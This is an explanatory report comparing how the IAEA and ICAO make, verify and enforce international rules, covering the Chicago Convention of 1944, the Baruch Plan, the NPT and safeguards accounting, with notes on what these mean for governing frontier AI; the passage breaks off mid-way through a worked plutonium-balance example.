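# The IAEA and ICAO compared: international inspection, national implementation and the governance of high-risk technology

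## What the two agencies do, and what "binding" and "enforcement" mean

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) are intergovernmental bodies that deal with technologies whose dangers cross borders. The IAEA sends its own inspectors into countries to check that nuclear material is not used in weapons. ICAO adopts technical rules for aviation, and each country puts those rules into its own law and supervises its own airlines. People who argue about how the world should govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often cite one agency or the other as a model, usually assuming that the IAEA can enforce its rules and ICAO cannot.

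### The two agencies

The IAEA began work in Vienna in 1957, after US President Eisenhower had proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, gives it two jobs that are in some tension. It promotes the peaceful use of atomic energy, and it ensures, so far as it is able, that the help it gives does not serve any military purpose. A government might deliberately take plutonium or enriched uranium from a civilian programme to build a bomb, and the agency's measures for checking that this does not happen are called safeguards. The IAEA had 181 member states in December 2025 and employs about 2,500 people, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. Every member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year, but most of the power lies with a Board of Governors of 35 states. The General Conference elects 22 of them, taking geography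 into account. The outgoing Board picks the other 13 from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so the leading nuclear countries can expect to keep their seats.

ICAO is a specialised agency of the United Nations, with headquarters in Montreal. Its founding treaty is the Convention on International Civil Aviation, negotiated in Chicago in 1944 and usually called the Chicago Convention. Max-EuP 2012's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)* explains that the treaty applies to civil aircraft and not to state aircraft, such as those of the police and the military. Its drafters were concerned mostly with unintended dangers. Aircraft crash because of error and bad maintenance, and a pilot who crosses a border needs the controllers on the other side to work by compatible rules. ICAO therefore mainly produces Standards and Recommended Practices, which are technical rules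 that its Council adopts as annexes to the Convention.

ICAO has 193 member countries, which meet in an Assembly. Between sessions, the Council governs and can investigate and arbitrate disputes. The Council grew from 36 seats to 40 in June 2026. Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye won the new seats that November (Gibertini, 2026, *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members*).

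### Sovereignty and consent

The members of both agencies are sovereign states. Under international law, this means that each has final authority in its own territory and that no outside body can make law for it without its agreement. Both agencies' founding treaties recognise this. Article 1 of the Chicago Convention recognises each state's sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Article III of the IAEA Statute requires the agency to work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States", subject to the Statute and to any agreements a state has made with the agency. A state can therefore choose to accept limits on its sovereignty.

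A state normally accepts such a limit in two steps. Its representatives first sign a treaty, which shows that the government approves of the text. The state later ratifies it, formally agreeing to be bound, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. If a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not by itself make a state a party. The IAEA Statute opened for signature on 26 October 1956 but took effect only after eighteen states had ratified it. These had to include at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, evidently because the drafters saw little use in a nuclear agency that the leading nuclear countries had not joined.

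Ratification can be very slow, even for a modest treaty amendment. On 6 October 2016, states signed a protocol adding four seats to ICAO's Council. It needed 128 ratifications, and ICAO received the 128th, from Ecuador, on 12 June 2026, more than nine and a half years later.

A state's consent can also bind it to changes it opposes. An amendment to the IAEA Statute takes effect for every member, including those that voted against it, once the General Conference has approved it by a two-thirds majority and two-thirds of all members have accepted it. Members agreed to this procedure when they joined. A state unwilling to be bound by an amendment may withdraw by written notice, an option that a system based on consent has to allow.

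### Obligation, verification and enforcement

Binding obligations, verification and enforcement are three separate things, although people often use "binding" to mean "enforced". A binding obligation is a duty that a state owes under law, whether or not anyone checks. Verification is checking whether the state does what it has agreed to do, by inspection, audit, measurement or other evidence. Enforcement is penalizing a state that breaks its obligations, or compelling it to comply. On a road, these correspond to the speed limit, the speed camera and the fine, and the limit applies even where there is no camera.

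The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, binds its parties as firmly as any other treaty, but it has no formal inspection process. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the Soviet Union breached the convention by running a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

A treaty can also bind a state without binding it to every rule that an agency makes. ICAO's members have ratified the Convention, and ICAO's standards are annexes to it. Under Article 38, a state may still decline an international standard, but it must notify ICAO that its own rules depart from it. This notice is called a difference. Albisinni (2022) notes that the standards are highly effective considering that they are "not formally binding".

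Joining the IAEA likewise does not by itself oblige a country to accept inspections. Under the agency's Statute, safeguards apply to projects that the agency assists, and otherwise only where states ask for them. In practice, a state accepts inspectors by concluding a separate safeguards agreement. Most of these agreements are with countries that have committed themselves, under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), not to possess nuclear weapons.

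### What each agency can do to a state that breaks the rules

The IAEA verifies compliance with the NPT rather than enforcing it, although people usually distinguish the two agencies by saying that the IAEA enforces and ICAO relies on its members. CNN, for instance, calls the IAEA the verification authority "to enforce" the NPT. The usual description of ICAO is roughly right. UN News' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* explains that ICAO is not a global regulator and cannot police the skies.

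An IAEA inspector who finds a breach reports it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board agrees that the state has broken its obligations, which is known as a non-compliance finding, it calls on the state to correct the breach and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. The agency has no other penalties, so a government that receives little from it has little to lose. The Statute also gives inspectors no means to force entry to a site.

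Anything harsher has to come from governments. Wasil and colleagues write that the IAEA supplies information and has no authority to take action directly. The Security Council can respond with trade restrictions, travel bans, asset freezes or military action, unless one of its five permanent members uses a veto. Each UN member has to apply the Council's sanctions at home, so they depend on national implementation, meaning a state's own laws, regulators and penalties that give effect to an international rule.

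ICAO's formal powers are greater than its reputation suggests. If two states disagree about the Chicago Convention or its annexes and cannot settle the matter by negotiation, either may ask the Council for a decision. The losing state can appeal to an arbitral tribunal or to the Permanent Court of International Justice, since replaced by the International Court of Justice. The Convention provides two penalties for non-compliance. Article 87 requires every member to bar an airline from its airspace if the Council has decided that the airline is not complying with a final decision. Article 88 says that the Assembly "shall" suspend the voting power of a state in default, although ICAO uses "may" in its own short answer to the question of whether states can sanction one another through it. The IAEA Statute has no close equivalent to the commitment by all members in Article 87 to exclude an offending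 business.

But enforcement has clear limits, and someone has to bring a case first. The overflight ban applies to an airline, and the states that control the airspace have to enforce it. In May 2021 a Ryanair flight from Greece to Lithuania was diverted to Minsk, where Belarusian authorities detained an opposition journalist on board. ICAO's Council called an urgent meeting, but UN News noted that the agency could not close the country's airspace or impose any other sanction. European Union leaders announced economic sanctions and plans to ban Belarusian airlines.

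Both systems also need national regulators for their everyday work. ICAO explicitly calls the implementation of its standards "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities" and refers complaints from the public to the country concerned. The role of national regulators is easier to miss in the nuclear case because the IAEA's inspectors are so visible. But inspectors mostly check accounts and operating records against the material on site, and somebody in the country has to make sure the plant keeps those records. The IAEA's agreements are with states, and it cannot fine a plant operator or take away a licence.

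### Five questions for comparing regimes

Asking whether a regime is "strong" or "binding" tends to mix these parts together. Five narrower questions keep them separate and apply to any regime of this kind, including one that doesn't exist yet.

| Question | IAEA (safeguards) | ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule? | States, through treaties and through the safeguards agreement that each concludes with the agency | States, through the Chicago Convention; the Council adopts the technical standards |
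| Who is bound? | States with a safeguards agreement, on the terms of that agreement | All 193 members, though a state may notify a difference from a standard |
| Who checks? | The agency's own inspectors, working partly from national records | National regulators check airlines; ICAO audits the regulators |
| Who judges a breach? | The Board of Governors (35 states) | The Council (40 states), when one state brings a dispute against another; the parties can appeal |
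| Who imposes the cost? | The Security Council and individual states; the agency can withdraw its own help and suspend membership rights | Other states, by closing their airspace; the Assembly can suspend voting rights |

The answers in the bottom row are similar, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one agency enforces and the other does not. The biggest difference is in the third row, where IAEA staff inspect the nuclear material itself, while ICAO's auditors assess the officials who inspect the aircraft.

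A smaller difference, in the fourth row, could matter a good deal in practice. An IAEA case can begin with an inspector's report, without one government accusing another. ICAO's treaty penalties apply only after one state has taken another to the Council, which a government may have many reasons to avoid. In both agencies, the judges are governments with their own interests. The Chicago Convention at least bars a Council member from voting on a dispute to which it is a party, while the IAEA Statute gives each Board member a vote with no such exception.

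### Why writers on AI policy cite the two agencies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers build a system's abilities from data during training. Policy writers use computing power, the number of calculations that chips can perform, as a measurable sign of how large that training is.

The IAEA appeals to people whose main worry is catastrophe. By mid-2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had both proposed an international agency for AI like the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, objected that AI would be harder to inspect. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that a routine inspection can detect, whereas AI is mostly software, which people can copy and use almost anywhere. Afina and Lewis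 did allow that training can take heavy investment and very large computers. Inspectors could perhaps track this computing power by counting chips, which are physical objects. Wasil and colleagues turned to the nuclear case because both technologies are dual-use, meaning that they have civilian and military uses. The record of earlier agreements on such technologies persuaded them that an AI agreement would probably need effective verification as its foundation.

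ICAO appeals to people thinking about an industry that sells across borders. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) came out of a workshop where the company brought together specialists on ICAO, the IAEA and several other institutions. Microsoft took from ICAO the idea of setting global standards that countries then apply consistently, because a person in one country can misuse a system built in a second to do harm in a third. Microsoft sells AI and would have to follow whatever rules emerged, so its interest in compatible national rules is unsurprising. Still, the main conclusion of *Global Governance* is sensible: the functions AI governance needs matter more than which institution it copies. A new regime does not have to take all five of its answers from the same column of the table above.

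## 1944: The Chicago Convention leaves aviation rules to national enforcement

Most of the ICAO column in that table dates from a conference held in Chicago from 1 November to 7 December 1944, during the Second World War. Some delegates wanted a far more powerful body than the one they got.

### What the delegates disagreed about

Two treaties already covered flying between countries, but neither covered the whole world. ICAO counts 33 states in the commission that administered the Paris Convention of 1919 and 11 that had ratified the Havana Convention of 1928, when there were about fifty sovereign states. The United States invited 55 governments to Chicago to arrange provisional air routes and discuss a new convention. It acknowledged in the invitation, which ICAO reproduces, that opinions differed on how much power an international body should have over economic matters. ICAO gives the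 number of countries that attended as 52 in one account and 54 in *International Civil Aviation Conference*. The Soviet Union refused to take part. The Southland Times, a New Zealand newspaper, complained in its editorial *Control of Civil Aviation* (1944) that this had weakened the conference from the beginning.

Australia and New Zealand asked for the most international control. In January 1944 their ministers had agreed to support an international authority that would control air routes between countries after the war, while each country kept control of its internal services, according to *Civil Aviation*, a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive. At Chicago the Australian air minister, Arthur Drakeford, explained that the authority would own aircraft and operate the routes on behalf of all nations, as an organ of the planned world security organisation (Papers Past's *Aviation Conference*).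 He argued that this would serve both peace and the rational development of air commerce. ATAG, an aviation industry group, describes the New Zealand version as a single global airline that all the participating countries would own and staff (*A global airline and the visionary spirit behind the Chicago Convention*).

Canada and Britain wanted a strong regulator. In March 1944 Canada had circulated a draft under which countries would let one another's airlines cross and land in their territory, but only if an international air authority had authorised the airline's operations. In *Back to the Future*, IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, describes the main quarrel as one between the United States, which wanted "freedom in the air", and Britain, which wanted "order in the air".

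Adolf Berle, who led the American delegation, had rejected the more ambitious plans months earlier. *209 McVey to Bruce* (McVey, 1944), an Australian official's cable, records a conversation on 22 June in which Berle called both the Australian-New Zealand and the Canadian proposals unacceptable and said that the Soviet Union also opposed internationalisation. He expected internationalisation to appeal only to countries that the war had overrun or that had little or no aircraft industry. His reasoning about other governments' motives also fits the United States, which had built up the world's largest aircraft industry during the war and could expect to do well in open competition.

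Early in the conference Berle offered Britain a compromise in which a convention would cover technical matters and the new body would only be consulted on political and economic ones, though its powers might grow later. Lord Swinton, who presented the British plan, seemed willing to accept, saying that Chicago had to produce some agreement, however limited (Papers Past). By 10 November the Australian-New Zealand proposal had failed, and the Grey River Argus' *No Global Control* (1944) reported that only a middle course remained. The weaker body probably won because the United States, which had the most aircraft, would not accept a stronger one, and nobody could run the world's air routes without American participation.

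The resulting treaty, whose text is in the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), made ICAO responsible for technical rules and left market access to governments. Under Article 6, no scheduled international service may fly over or into a country without that country's permission. A provisional organisation, which the *Interim agreement between the United States of America and other powers* (1944) limited to three years, operated until the Convention took effect on 4 April 1947. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) lists the amendments in force by that year, none of which altered the articles on technical standards.

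### How the Council makes a rule

Each state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace under Article 1, so common rules require states' consent. States gave that consent in general terms in Article 37 by undertaking to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules. The same article directs ICAO to adopt standards on listed subjects, including air traffic control, personnel licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation, and allows it to add other matters of safety, regularity and efficiency.

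Article 54 makes the Council responsible for adopting standards, and Article 90 sets out the procedure. Two-thirds of the Council must vote for a new annex or an amendment to an existing one. The Council then submits it to every member state, and it takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of member states register their disapproval first.

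The Council has 40 seats, so 27 votes are enough to adopt a standard. Stopping it would take objections from 97 of the 193 member states, and states that don't respond are counted as accepting. Amending the Convention itself is much harder, as the slow enlargement of the Council showed, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The drafters gave the Council a faster procedure for technical rules because these have to keep up with changes in aircraft.

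The Council can still allow plenty of time when countries have to change their laws. ICAO recently tightened Annex 13, which covers accident investigation, but the new standards do not take effect until 23 November 2028, so that countries can update their laws and procedures (The Tribune's *Global aviation body tightens rules for independent probes*).

In return for the fast procedure, states have the right to file a difference under Article 38. A state that finds a standard impracticable or "deems it necessary" to have a different rule can file one, but must do so immediately. When a standard is amended, a state that does not change its own rules has sixty days from adoption to give notice or indicate what it proposes to do, so it may have to declare a difference before the amendment takes effect. The Council must then tell all the other states. Nobody has to approve the difference, and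 the state does not have to promise to remove it.

### Licences and access to foreign airspace

Filing a difference can still lead other states to reject the filing state's certificates and licences. An aircraft on an international flight must carry a certificate of airworthiness and a licence for each crew member. The state of registration issues or validates these documents, and foreign authorities may inspect them when the aircraft lands. Article 33 requires other states to recognise them as valid, but only if the requirements behind them meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards.

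A country with weaker requirements therefore loses its right to have its certificates accepted abroad. Under Article 39, a pilot's licence must list any ways in which the pilot falls short of the international standard, and Article 40 bars a pilot with such a licence from flying internationally without the permission of each state entered. A country with stricter rules than ICAO's may also have to file a difference, but Article 33 still protects its certificates.

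This gives a government with an international airline a strong reason to meet the minimum. It matters much less to a government whose aircraft never leave the country. The harm from being refused also depends on which country refuses, since losing access to a large neighbouring market could ruin an airline.

The arrangement also depends on states admitting their own failings. When a government files a difference, every other regulator learns of it, but they get no such notice when a government passes a good law and never applies it. Article 54 requires the Council to report infractions of the Convention to member states, but the treaty gave it no inspectors to find them. As late as October 2026, Iran submitted a paper to ICAO's Legal Committee on developing a uniform procedure for identifying and reporting infractions, according to ICAO's list of the meeting's documents. Audits by ICAO and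 bans on foreign airlines, which began in the 1990s, have partly filled the gap.

### A licensing standard, step by step

Suppose ICAO wants airline pilots to complete ten hours of simulator training in recovering from a stall, a dangerous loss of lift. The Air Navigation Commission, an expert body that recently grew from 19 members to 21 (ATC News, *International community enhances governance of global aviation*, 2026), recommends an amendment to Annex 1, which covers personnel licensing. Governments settle their positions before the Council meets. Before the Council considered Amendment 176, an earlier change to this annex, in March 2020, the European Union prepared a position that supported it and suggested ways to keep some flexibility.

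The Council adopts the new amendment on 1 March 2027, with at least 27 votes, and sends it to all members the same day. It takes effect by 1 June unless 97 of them object. Even then, pilots have no new duty under national law. Each country still has to write the ten hours into its licensing rules, and its regulator has to refuse a licence to anyone who hasn't done them.

Country A has no suitable simulator and decides to keep its existing rule. It notifies ICAO by 30 April, sixty days after the vote, and ICAO informs the other members. Country A has now met its obligation under Article 38. Its pilots can keep flying at home, but new licences must carry a note that the holder has not completed the simulator training.

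One of these pilots is due to fly an airliner to Country B. Country B does not have to recognise the licence, because the requirement behind it is below the minimum. It can turn the pilot away or grant permission, perhaps on condition that the pilot first does the ten hours in a simulator elsewhere. A third country might accept the same licence without conditions, because the Convention permits refusal but does not require it. Country A's airline may well have to pay for simulator time abroad for its international crews, even though Country A has not changed its law.

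If Country B refuses and Country A believes its training is just as good, Country A can take the disagreement to the Council. Ordinarily, though, Country B's regulator decides.

### How binding are the standards?

Albisinni's description of the standards as "not formally binding" is one side of an old argument among lawyers. Supporters of this view can point to Article 38, which lets a government decline a standard by letter and so makes the standards seem less like law. They can also point out that states ratify the Convention but not its annexes, and that under Article 54 the Council designates standards as annexes only "for convenience", which suggests that the designation does not make them part of the treaty.

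The opposing argument also relies on Article 38. A state would need a procedure for departing from a standard only if the standard otherwise applied to it. On this reading, a standard binds every state that has not filed a difference. The Council's power to decide disputes about the annexes as well as the Convention gives this reading some support.

The second reading seems better, at least for a state that neither complies nor gives notice. The duty to notify is in the Convention itself, so such a state breaches a treaty whatever the legal status of the annexes. But the duty is easy to meet, since the government itself judges what is impracticable or necessary. For a state willing to give notice, the two readings have nearly the same result, and the possible loss of recognition abroad is likely to matter more than which reading is correct. Recommended practices raise less of a problem because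 Article 38 requires notice only of departures from standards.

### The high seas, where there is no opt-out

The argument does not arise over the high seas for the rules of the air, the traffic rules for aircraft in flight that ICAO publishes as Annex 2. Over its own territory, a state must keep its traffic rules as close to ICAO's as possible, but it can still file a difference. The high seas belong to no state, so no national rule can replace ICAO's there. Article 12 provides that the rules in force "shall be those established under this Convention". Twenty-seven Council votes can therefore change the law for every civil aircraft crossing the Atlantic, including aircraft from countries that voted against the change.

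The exact scope of this power is still not fully settled after eighty years. According to ICAO's *Report of the Legal Commission* (2025), a task force on Article 12 was consulting the Air Navigation Commission in June 2025 on what counts as a rule for the flight and manoeuvre of aircraft.

Even over the high seas, enforcement is national. Each state undertakes to make sure that aircraft carrying its nationality mark obey the rules wherever they are, and to ensure that violators are prosecuted. If an airliner leaves its assigned altitude over the mid-Atlantic, the country that registered it must act. If this happens over a foreign country, that country must act too, but the crew may have returned home before it finishes investigating.

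Brazil and the United States described the practical difficulties in a paper for ICAO's Assembly, *Article 12 of the Chicago Convention* (2019). The airline's home regulator depends on evidence from the country where the violation took place, and the report may pass through several agencies or through diplomatic channels. Officials may decide that a minor violation isn't worth the effort. The two governments asked for a better way to send these reports, with a named contact in each country. The Assembly's Legal Commission agreed unanimously to add the subject to ICAO's legal work programme, but money was short, so it settled for a task force or a group within the secretariat (ICAO's *Report on Agenda Item 38*).

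The results reached ICAO's Legal Committee seven years later, at its session in Montreal on 26–30 October 2026 (*40th Session of the Legal Committee*). ICAO conceded that enforcement of the rules of the air was "inconsistent, and coordination is often lacking", according to a summary by the industry news service CAPA, *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'*. The committee proposed ICAO's first guidance document on carrying out Article 12 and an online platform for countries to notify one another of possible violations. It also considered that a state can meet its duty through administrative penalties, civil actions or educational measures, not only through criminal prosecution. This is a relaxed reading of a treaty that uses the word "prosecution", but it may lead to more cases, because a regulator can fine a pilot or order retraining far more easily than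 it can have a minor altitude error tried in a criminal court.

The committee stressed that the guidance and the platform are "facilitative and non-binding", according to an ICAO statement in ATC News' *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (2026). The proposals now go to the Council. CAPA notes that ICAO's legal director has warned that geopolitical tensions are distracting the organization's governing bodies. If the Council approves the proposals, a regulator that wants to act should get its evidence sooner, but a government that would rather not punish its own pilots could still ignore the message.

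## 1946 to 1972: How nuclear inspection became compulsory for most states

The United States refused at Chicago in 1944 to let an international body own the world's airlines, but less than two years later it proposed that one should own the world's most dangerous nuclear plants. The atomic bomb had changed American thinking. In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against the bomb and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls, and the American representative needed a plan to present to it.

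### Why the first American plan did not rely on inspectors

A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explained that they had first looked for a workable inspection system. They concluded unanimously that inspection alone would not work as long as governments could make plutonium and enriched uranium themselves.

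The main difficulty Barnard and colleagues saw with inspection was that peaceful and military nuclear work share most of the same steps. A government could run a plant lawfully for years and then turn its output into bombs, so inspectors would have to watch permitted plants for small signs of bad faith. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing a uranium gas through porous barriers. Besides checking meters, the inspectors would have to track the whereabouts of scientists and probably of students. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would want such an "immense and dreary task". They also thought that an agency with no research of its own would fall behind, because its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Above all, they feared that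 each government would suspect its rivals of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would control uranium from the mine onwards, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on nuclear explosives. Countries could keep other research and the safer kinds of reactor, under the Authority's licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because any enrichment plant the Authority did not run would be a violation, whatever its owner intended, and inspectors would only have to find it.

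The Authority would need to control only one raw material, because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. The plan also called for the Authority to supply national power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that such fuel is not technically possible. They also describe how the consultants planned to spread the Authority's plants among several countries, so that no single country would be left holding all of them if the arrangement broke down.

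### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN commission, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but, by Zaidi and Dafoe's account, left more of the mining and refining to private companies. His main addition was punishment for violators. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the treaty fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. He also proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

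Baruch justified this by the shortage of time. He thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only twelve months or less if it seized one of the Authority's plants. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all of them within three months after the treaty took effect. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violators under its own law, as countries do under the Chicago Convention when a pilot breaks the rules of the air. When other delegates criticised this, Gromyko said that they had misread him and that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. But the Soviet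 Union could veto any such sanctions.

The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse the American plan. The United States would keep its bombs until the last stage, while everyone else gave up the right to make them. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly (Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*). One of the first steps was a survey of uranium deposits, which would have exposed Soviet secrets before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have abandoned the process partway through with little to lose. Gromyko also objected that removing the Security Council veto meant rewriting the UN Charter, according to a cable from the Australian delegation at the United Nations.

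Joseph Stalin also wanted his own bomb. He had started a crash programme in August 1945, and Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviet position on inspection softened nonetheless. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The Wilson Center cautions that this does not show he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

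At the end of December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

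The quarrel over the veto probably received more attention than it deserved. Some delegates were already calling Baruch's clause "unrealistic" in private on the day he spoke, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto had almost no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war, and a UN vote would not have changed that threat's credibility much. The order of the steps was a harder problem. Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first, and neither had much reason to trust that the other would follow. By their account, American officials had lost whatever hope they had by the middle of 1946 and were negotiating for propaganda.

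### The 1957 Statute: inspection in return for help

The next serious American proposal, Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, was far more modest. By then Britain had the bomb too. Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* credits the initiative with laying the groundwork for effective nuclear governance, "whether by design or accident". It led to the creation of the IAEA in 1957 to help countries with nuclear technology and check how they used that help. The agency owned no mines and could not forbid anyone to build a reactor.

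Article III.A.5 of the IAEA Statute allows safeguards in three situations. The agency applies them to materials, equipment, facilities and information that it has provided or arranged. It can also apply them to a deal between countries if the parties ask, as when one government sells another a reactor and both want an outsider to check its use, and to any of a country's own nuclear activities if that country asks. A government that built a reactor without outside help did not have to accept inspections unless it had requested them.

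Article XII gives the agency wide rights, but only within the project under safeguards. It may examine the design of a reactor and demand operating records. A country needs the agency's approval for its method of reprocessing, the chemical treatment that extracts plutonium from used fuel. The agency can also require the country to deposit surplus plutonium with it so that no stockpile builds up. Inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded items, as far as they need it to account for the material and check that the country is keeping its promises. The government may send an escort if the escort does not delay them.

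The drafters evidently expected the agency to become a major supplier of nuclear material. Under Article IX, members would hand material over to the agency, which would store, protect and distribute it, taking care not to concentrate large amounts in any one country. The Statute even includes guards in the agency's staff.

This expectation helps to explain the penalties for a breach. The Board of Governors reports a breach to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the country does not then correct it, the Board's main recourse is to withdraw help, including materials and equipment that another member supplied for the project. The Board can also recommend that the General Conference suspend the country's membership rights. Losing the agency's uranium would have been a heavy penalty for a country that ran its reactors on it. In practice, most countries bought reactors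 and fuel from other governments and from companies, so the agency had little to withhold. The three amendments that the IAEA lists up to 1989 all concern the Board's composition and left these powers unchanged.

During the 1960s the Board worked out standard procedures for such cases. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the 1968 version, INFCIRC/66/Rev.2. (INFCIRC is short for "information circular", the series in which the IAEA publishes its agreements.) A country with this type of agreement accepts safeguards on specified facilities or materials, and on the plutonium those facilities produce. The IAEA has described this approach as "facility oriented". If a country imported one reactor under safeguards and built another to its own design, inspectors could account for all the plutonium at the first without knowing whether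 the country was using the second to make a bomb.

### From request to obligation

The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed this gap for the countries that joined it without nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Under Article III, every non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty must conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. The safeguards apply whether the country imported the material, received it from the IAEA or produced it at home. Article III also bars all parties, including those with nuclear weapons, from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will cover the material concerned.

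Inspection was now compulsory in the sense that a state could not join the treaty and refuse inspection. Joining remained voluntary, and a party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a clause North Korea later invoked. But while a state remains a party, it has no equivalent of the right under the Chicago Convention to file a difference and keep its own rule.

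The treaty left the details to separate agreements, and the Board approved a model for them. The model, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), is usually known as INFCIRC/153, and an agreement based on it is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Such an agreement gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all the material the treaty covers. It lasts as long as the state is a party to the treaty, so a state that leaves the treaty also ends inspections under the agreement.

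The new system was narrower than the Statute in one respect. The Statute is concerned with "any military purpose", whereas the sole purpose of INFCIRC/153 is to verify that nobody diverts material to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. A navy may therefore put enriched uranium in a submarine reactor, provided the government tells the IAEA, promises not to use the uranium in explosives and agrees on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The IAEA has no right to approve the submarine or learn anything classified about it. Safeguards resume when the uranium returns to peaceful use, but the exception is considerable because inspectors cannot track the material until then.

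### The national accounts behind the inspections

Under INFCIRC/153, each state must set up a national system to account for nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies that system's findings. The agency must make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating its work, although it also takes its own measurements.

The system divides nuclear sites into "material balance areas". An area might be a storage hall or one section of a factory, so long as the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves it. The operator records each movement and periodically takes stock of what is there. The state sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material, then reports any change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. It also reports the results of each stocktaking within 30 days. Operators must keep the records for at least five years. The IAEA uses the reports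 to build its own inventory for the whole country.

The quality of the national system affects how much inspection a country receives. When the IAEA decides how often to visit, it considers whether the national accountants are independent of the plant operators, whether reports arrive promptly and whether they agree with the agency's own measurements. A competent national regulator saves the agency work, much as a competent aviation regulator saves other countries from having to check each foreign pilot.

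INFCIRC/153 excludes mining and ore processing, and full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The consultants of 1946 had wanted to control uranium from the mine onward. A country can also ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts, totalling up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium (with the uranium counted at less than its full weight) and ten tonnes of natural uranium.

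### What a 1% error means in a large plutonium plant

At the end of each accounting period, the operator and the IAEA compare what should be in the area with what they find there:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

"Shipments" here includes waste and other recorded losses. The answer would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing were stolen. In practice it almost never is, because scales and chemical analyses are imperfect and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. The answer can even be negative, meaning that the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

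The aim of safeguards under INFCIRC/153 is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities". The document gives no figure for a significant quantity. The IAEA's working values are roughly the amounts from which it cannot rule out the manufacture of a bomb:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
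| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

Consider an imaginary reprocessing plant that handles 800 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year. If 1% of the fuel is plutonium, then 8,000 kg of plutonium passes through the plant annually. The year begins with 300 kg in stock. The plant receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 360 kg left at the end:

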